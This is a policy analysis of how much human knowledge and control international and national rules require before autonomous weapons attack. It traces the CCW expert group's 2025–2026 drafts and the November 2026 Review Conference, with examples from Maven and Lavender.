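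Independent checks take time, and recent American practice suggests that commanders may use the time software saves to attack more targets. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes a spokesman for US Central Command as saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that their users may have been unable to keep up.

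In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies Maven, says that planners of the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed 50 to 100 people and six months for about 1,000 targets. In Iran, he says, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a break, they spent about five minutes on each target, which is hardly enough time to find out who last looked at a building. However, Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have spent much longer checking the same targets.

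According to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating in March whether Maven played a part in the strike on the Minab school. No public evidence has established that it did.

Maven's early use in Somalia gives some reason to doubt that such software protects civilians by itself. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the US military introduced AI to its targeting there, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The rise does not show that AI caused the harm, because the US government also relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Pentagon launched Maven. But it is evidence against the claim that better software can be expected to make up for looser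 rules.

Another officer defended relying on Lavender by saying that war leaves no time to investigate every target, and that junior militants were not worth the manpower. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour per name, 100 analysts working eight-hour days would need about 46 days. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, and much of the intelligence would have gone out of date, so the analysts would have had to check again before each strike. But if the military didn't have time to investigate everyone on the list, it could also have attacked fewer of them.

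## What states have agreed to require: national policy and the CCW text of 2026

So far, governments have said only in general terms how much an officer must know before an attack, both in policies for their own forces and in agreements with other governments.

The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not specify how much information they need, but some of its other rules would provide information. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls easily. An officer whose aircraft met these rules would know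 a good deal about the aircraft before sending it over ten kilometres of road, but might know very little about the village at the northern end. The directive relies on the existing law of war for what the officer must know about the village.

The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. In some contexts, the officer could therefore comply by confining the aircraft to part of the road for an hour, without ever seeing what it struck. Someone has to know the context to decide which kind of involvement it calls for, but the policy doesn't specify how well they must know it.

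The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe came closer to the terms of the dispute between Article 36 and ICRAC. Its members are national parliamentarians, and its resolutions do not bind governments. The Assembly's 2023 text on these weapons combines "sufficient knowledge" with "adequate situational awareness". The second phrase combines Article 36's "adequate" with ICRAC's "situational awareness", so a person would have to take in the situation as well as receive data about it, but would not have to know everything. This is a sensible compromise, though it still needs a test for what counts as "sufficient" and "adequate".

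### The draft of December 2025

The CCW's 128 member states worked on the problem in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Between 2024 and 2026, the group had to formulate elements of a possible agreement by consensus, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows what the members had provisionally accepted before the final year, with no part settled until they agreed on the whole.

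Its central requirement was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The table lists the provisions that affect what a user must know and shows what happened to each in 2026.

| Provision in December 2025 | What somebody must know | Who, and when | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack | How the weapon will behave in this place, and what it might harm | No person named; before the attack | Still in the July draft |
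| A human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets | What the weapon may select, and the consequences | "A human"; no time given | Negotiators cut the accompanying reference to ethics |
| Users adequately anticipate and control the effects, including through limits on target types, duration, area and number of strikes | Target, weapon and context | "Those responsible for their use"; mainly before launch | The chair left the number of strikes out of a proposal in the final week |
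| The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human | Nothing more, but what the user knew at launch stays relevant | From launch to the end of the mission | Absent from the final report, according to France |
| Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-deactivation | When to stop the weapon, if it depends on a human to stop it | No person named; after launch | The ability to deactivate was still under discussion in the final week |
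| A defined perimeter and military objects only | Where civilians are, and what kind of object the weapon will strike | No person named; before launch | The July draft lacked the limit to objects that are military by nature |
| People understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, through testing and training | The weapon, in various circumstances | Commanders and operators; before deployment | Changed to a requirement that the use and effects "can be understood" |

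Most of these provisions used "should", and none would have required a live picture of the target area. The words "and/or" would have let the officer launch an aircraft without a radio link if it destroyed itself after an hour. ICRAC had wanted a person to be able to abort the attack, which requires someone to notice a reason to abort. A self-destruct timer works without anyone watching, but it would not stop the aircraft from attacking a convoy of refugees that arrived after ten minutes.

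The draft required commanders and operators to understand the weapon, "those responsible" to anticipate its effects, and "a human" to assess the law. These could be three different people. Moyes had insisted that the information must come together in somebody's judgement, but the draft did not clearly guarantee this.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The group held its last session in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. Between the first draft and the final report, in den Bosch proposed changing the central phrase from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only "judgment", whereas before it could also describe "control".

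Israel's delegate welcomed the change, according to an unofficial transcript that the United Nations (2026) produced by automatic speech recognition. He thought people could easily read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control over the weapon while it operates. In his view, people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate the weapon. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one kind of control that an armed force may need. She said it was critical for humans to keep the judgement that the law requires, which they then put into effect through limits on the system and its use.

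The British argument is sound but incomplete. If the officer programs the aircraft not to cross a line south of the village, the boundary will restrain it whether or not anyone is watching. But someone must know where the village is to draw the line, and must also know whether its people have moved since then. An automatic control reduces what the officer must know during the flight but makes the knowledge behind its settings more important.

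OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a participant from the Korean peace organisation Peacemomo, reports that the United States led the states that favoured the new word order, including Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China wanted "judgement" first. Egypt's delegate objected that a state might claim to have complied merely by fitting a safety device to the machine. Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for the word "human" to apply to both nouns. The final report kept the new word order.

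A less visible dispute concerned how long human judgement must last. Under In den Bosch's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Norway's delegate said this implied that a determination before activation would always be enough. She wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operated, including when changing circumstances required them to reconsider. Pakistan's delegate added that a commander could satisfy the proposed sentence by making a prediction in good faith, even if he had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

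Singapore's delegate had already objected to a similar requirement in an Irish proposal, because a capacity to act "throughout the operation" seemed to imply constant human control. When an air-defence system has seconds to respond to an incoming missile, a human may be unable to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that it did not want constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

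This disagreement matters more to the officer than the order of the nouns. Under in den Bosch's proposal, the officer could have met the requirement by reasonably judging at noon that the road was safe enough, even if the aircraft was still searching at two. Under Norway's version, the officer would also have needed a way to learn of changes that called for a new judgement and a way to act on that judgement. Norway's version would have brought the text closer to ICRAC's first condition.

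The compromise, as OhmyNews quotes it, begins "regardless of how control is exercised" and continues that "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with the applicable law of war, and "to implement such measures in practice". Ireland and Norway had pressed for days for such a sentence. It is better than a duty only to determine the measures, because an officer who decides that the village makes a video link necessary must also fit one. It also implies some minimum of information, since nobody can work out which measures an attack needs while knowing nothing about the place. However, the quoted words do not mention changing circumstances. A state could argue that the officer had already met the requirement by noon, although states party to Additional Protocol I would still have to take constant care.

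### The words about the weapon

On 3 September, the draft still contained requirements on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which were not in the December text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) shows that the July draft had included them. In August, the ICRC urged states to keep them because, together with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate, they put the prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

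In the United Nations (2026) transcript for 3 September, In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the words as agreed legal terms or share an understanding of them, and said he had added clarifications. Armenia's delegate still counted reliability among the safeguards in the text that day. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), all four references were gone when the meeting ended early on 5 September. The organisation blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

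The four words cover different parts of what an officer needs to know. Reliability concerns the aircraft's mistakes in general, and predictability concerns its mistakes on this particular road. The references to them would have made states responsible for providing evidence of both. Without those references, the officer still has to anticipate the attack's effects to comply with the law of war, but has less assurance that anyone has produced the evidence.

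Explainability would help an officer understand why the aircraft treats one vehicle as a target and ignores another. If software selects the target two hours after launch, an explanation of that choice comes too late for the officer, but an explanation of the target profile before launch could show that an armoured ambulance matches it. Article 36 similarly demanded that users know what will trigger a strike. Removing the word makes it easier for a state to field a neural network whose choices even its developers cannot explain.

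Traceability mainly helps people after an attack. Investigators can use records of sensor readings, software versions and human decisions to find out why an aircraft hit the wrong vehicle. If they share what they find, the next officer can avoid the same mistake. Without these records, a unit may know only that an aircraft exploded somewhere on the road, and will have no better estimate of its error rate after a hundred missions than after the first.

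The states that objected were reasonably concerned about vague terms. "Explainable" could mean that an engineer can reconstruct a decision in a month, or that a soldier can understand it in seconds. But negotiators could have met that objection by defining the words, as in den Bosch had begun to do. The Pentagon's own 2023 directive required AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, which include traceability and reliability. A government can consistently impose such requirements on itself while refusing to let other governments interpret them, but imposing them makes it harder for that government to argue that the words are too unclear for armed forces to use.

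Under the December text, states were to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In den Bosch also changed this wording in September because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure. When he presented the final report to a preparatory committee the following week, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript. He was right that no state can guarantee what an officer understands, but a state can test officers before it lets them use a weapon. The problem on the Vincennes was that the captain did not know the airliner was climbing, although anyone in the right seat could have understood this from the console.

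Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed references to design and development. Engineers make many of the decisions that determine what a weapon will strike, for example by choosing the images from which it learns to recognise a tank, and an officer who receives the finished weapon has to rely on their work. At the preparatory meeting, In den Bosch pointed out that the report still contains measures for various stages of a weapon's life, but France's delegate listed several missing elements, including reviews of modified systems, limits on how a weapon may change its own mission parameters, and technical details of testing. Limits on changing mission parameters matter because, if a weapon can widen its own search area, what the officer knew about the original area may no longer be enough.

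### When people have chosen a "specific group of targets"

These requirements apply only to weapons that fit the report's description of an autonomous weapon, and that description partly depends on what people know about the target. The December draft covered a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters. The final version adds a sentence about a "specific group of targets".

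According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on 4 September that the phrase refers to a grouping determined by the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a category or class of targets and it selects which objects to strike, it remains an autonomous weapon. By implication, a weapon that attacks only a group its users have identified can fall outside the description.

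Moyes's example of eight vehicles in a wood shows how this might work. A commander who has just filmed the vehicles and sends a weapon to destroy them has identified a particular formation. A commander who sends the same weapon to destroy any armoured vehicle within 20 kilometres has named a class. In an intermediate case, the filmed vehicles drive away and mix with others. The commander may still have determined a specific group in his own mind, but if the weapon recognises only "armoured vehicle", it cannot tell the original eight from an ambulance on the same chassis.

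Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and the ICRC preferred "group of specific targets", according to OhmyNews. Pakistan's delegate warned that a crowd defined only by a profile, such as uniforms or rifles, might count as a specific group, and a weapon choosing people from it would then escape the rules. In den Bosch's explanation rules out that reading, but it is an oral statement on the record and not part of the sentence. The alternative wording would have made it clearer that somebody must know each target. It might also have covered a salvo of missiles that divide a known line of tanks among themselves, which Amoroso and Tamburrini considered under close human control.

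### No new obligation, on Türkiye's reading

Türkiye joined the consensus after putting its interpretation on record. Its delegate said that references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She said that "must" in the text applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations, which matters to Türkiye because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. She also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

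Türkiye is right that the report does not bind anyone by itself. The group wrote it without prejudging the nature of any future instrument. The other side did not ask for constant control, and Norway and Pakistan had both supported wording that expressly excluded such a requirement. In its statement, Türkiye did not answer the more difficult question of whether a person must be able to intervene at particular moments.

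The ICRC's delegate told the session that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, though the ICRC agrees that the law does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. The delegate said this requirement follows from existing rules, because users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC therefore regarded the listed measures, such as limits on targets, time and area, as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though their details would vary. Israel and Canada denied that the list was a set of obligations. Norway liked a proposed introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

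That ambiguity helped the delegates agree, but an officer who has no information about the northern end of the road still can't tell whether confining the aircraft to the south is required or just one useful option. The ICRC, Norway and Nigeria also wanted to restore the limit on the number of strikes. Norway's delegate explained that under such a limit, the weapon needs new authorisation after a certain number of engagements. An officer who has to authorise a second strike can first ask what has changed since the first.

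In its August paper, the ICRC had called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations but said that a treaty would need more. It repeated its earlier calls to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature. Under the second rule, the officer would not have to find out whether a bus on the road was still carrying soldiers, because a bus would not be a permitted target.

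The United States opposes making human control a separate legal standard. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, US delegates argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that the law of war does not require. They said states understood this and similar phrases differently, and they wanted the group to spell out existing rules and the measures that help people follow them. At the preparatory committee, the US delegate praised the paragraphs on human judgment and control for explaining how they support compliance with the law.

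This approach could produce more useful guidance than an undefined adjective. With a detailed account of verification under Article 57, an officer could know when to take another photograph. But that would require agreement on details, and the American delegate acknowledged that the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. During the September session, the United States also suggested that people weigh the relevant factors in good faith, using the "information reasonably available at the time". Under this wording, as under the Galić test, an officer could not ignore a report they already had. But the phrase sets no minimum, so by itself it would not prevent an officer from launching with very little information.

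Russia's delegate told the same committee that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions. He said the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and he considered human control important for complying with the law. But Russia wants each state to decide what form this control takes. Under that position, one army could require a live video link for the officer's mission while another accepted a two-hour-old photograph, and both could claim that the weapon was under human control.

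Stop Killer Robots had told the group in March that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control, and that a chain of command must always be human. The first claim is too strong if it means that a commander who uses a weapon without meaningful control over it bears no responsibility. It is more persuasive as a warning that an army could assign every decision to a named officer even if none of those officers knew enough to prevent an unlawful strike.

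### Closer to "adequate" than to "full"

Neither the national policies nor the CCW report adopts ICRAC's demand for full awareness of the target area. They allow people to control weapons indirectly, and the British policy expressly allows them to do so by setting limits before an attack. A commander can use a weapon without watching the area if the circumstances and the weapon's limits justify it. This is much closer to Article 36's position, because what the commander must know depends on the attack.

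The report still falls short of Article 36's standard. Article 36 wanted users to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to judge an attack's legality. The report's compromise sentence requires people to judge which measures are necessary to comply with the law, which assumes that they have this information. But the group removed the words that would most clearly have required states to provide evidence about the weapon, and it changed the text so that understanding need only be possible. A state could endorse the report and still give its officer a manufacturer's sales figures, a short course and an old photograph. The ordinary law of war would then determine whether the officer may launch, and the report would add little guidance.

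The Parliamentary Assembly's formula comes closest to combining the two standards, because it includes awareness as well as knowledge. It has the least authority of the texts, though. The American directive requires the most evidence about the weapon's behaviour, but it applies only to the Pentagon's forces and leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to be decided case by case.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

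The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria had told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining issues. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but they could not open negotiations there on their own because the CCW decides by consensus.

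Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed to negotiate a binding instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed to "develop" an instrument instead.

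The experts now have two years to do so. They may also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

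The decision changes the experts' task from producing possible elements of an instrument to producing the instrument itself. It also gives states a chance to restore what they removed in September. France has asked for more work on testing and on weapons that change their own mission parameters, and the United States wants to examine when modified systems need a new review. Both subjects affect whether an officer's knowledge of a weapon is still correct when it strikes. But the states that objected to including predictability and explainability in September can block those words again, and in the meantime their officers will keep using autonomous weapons under national rules.
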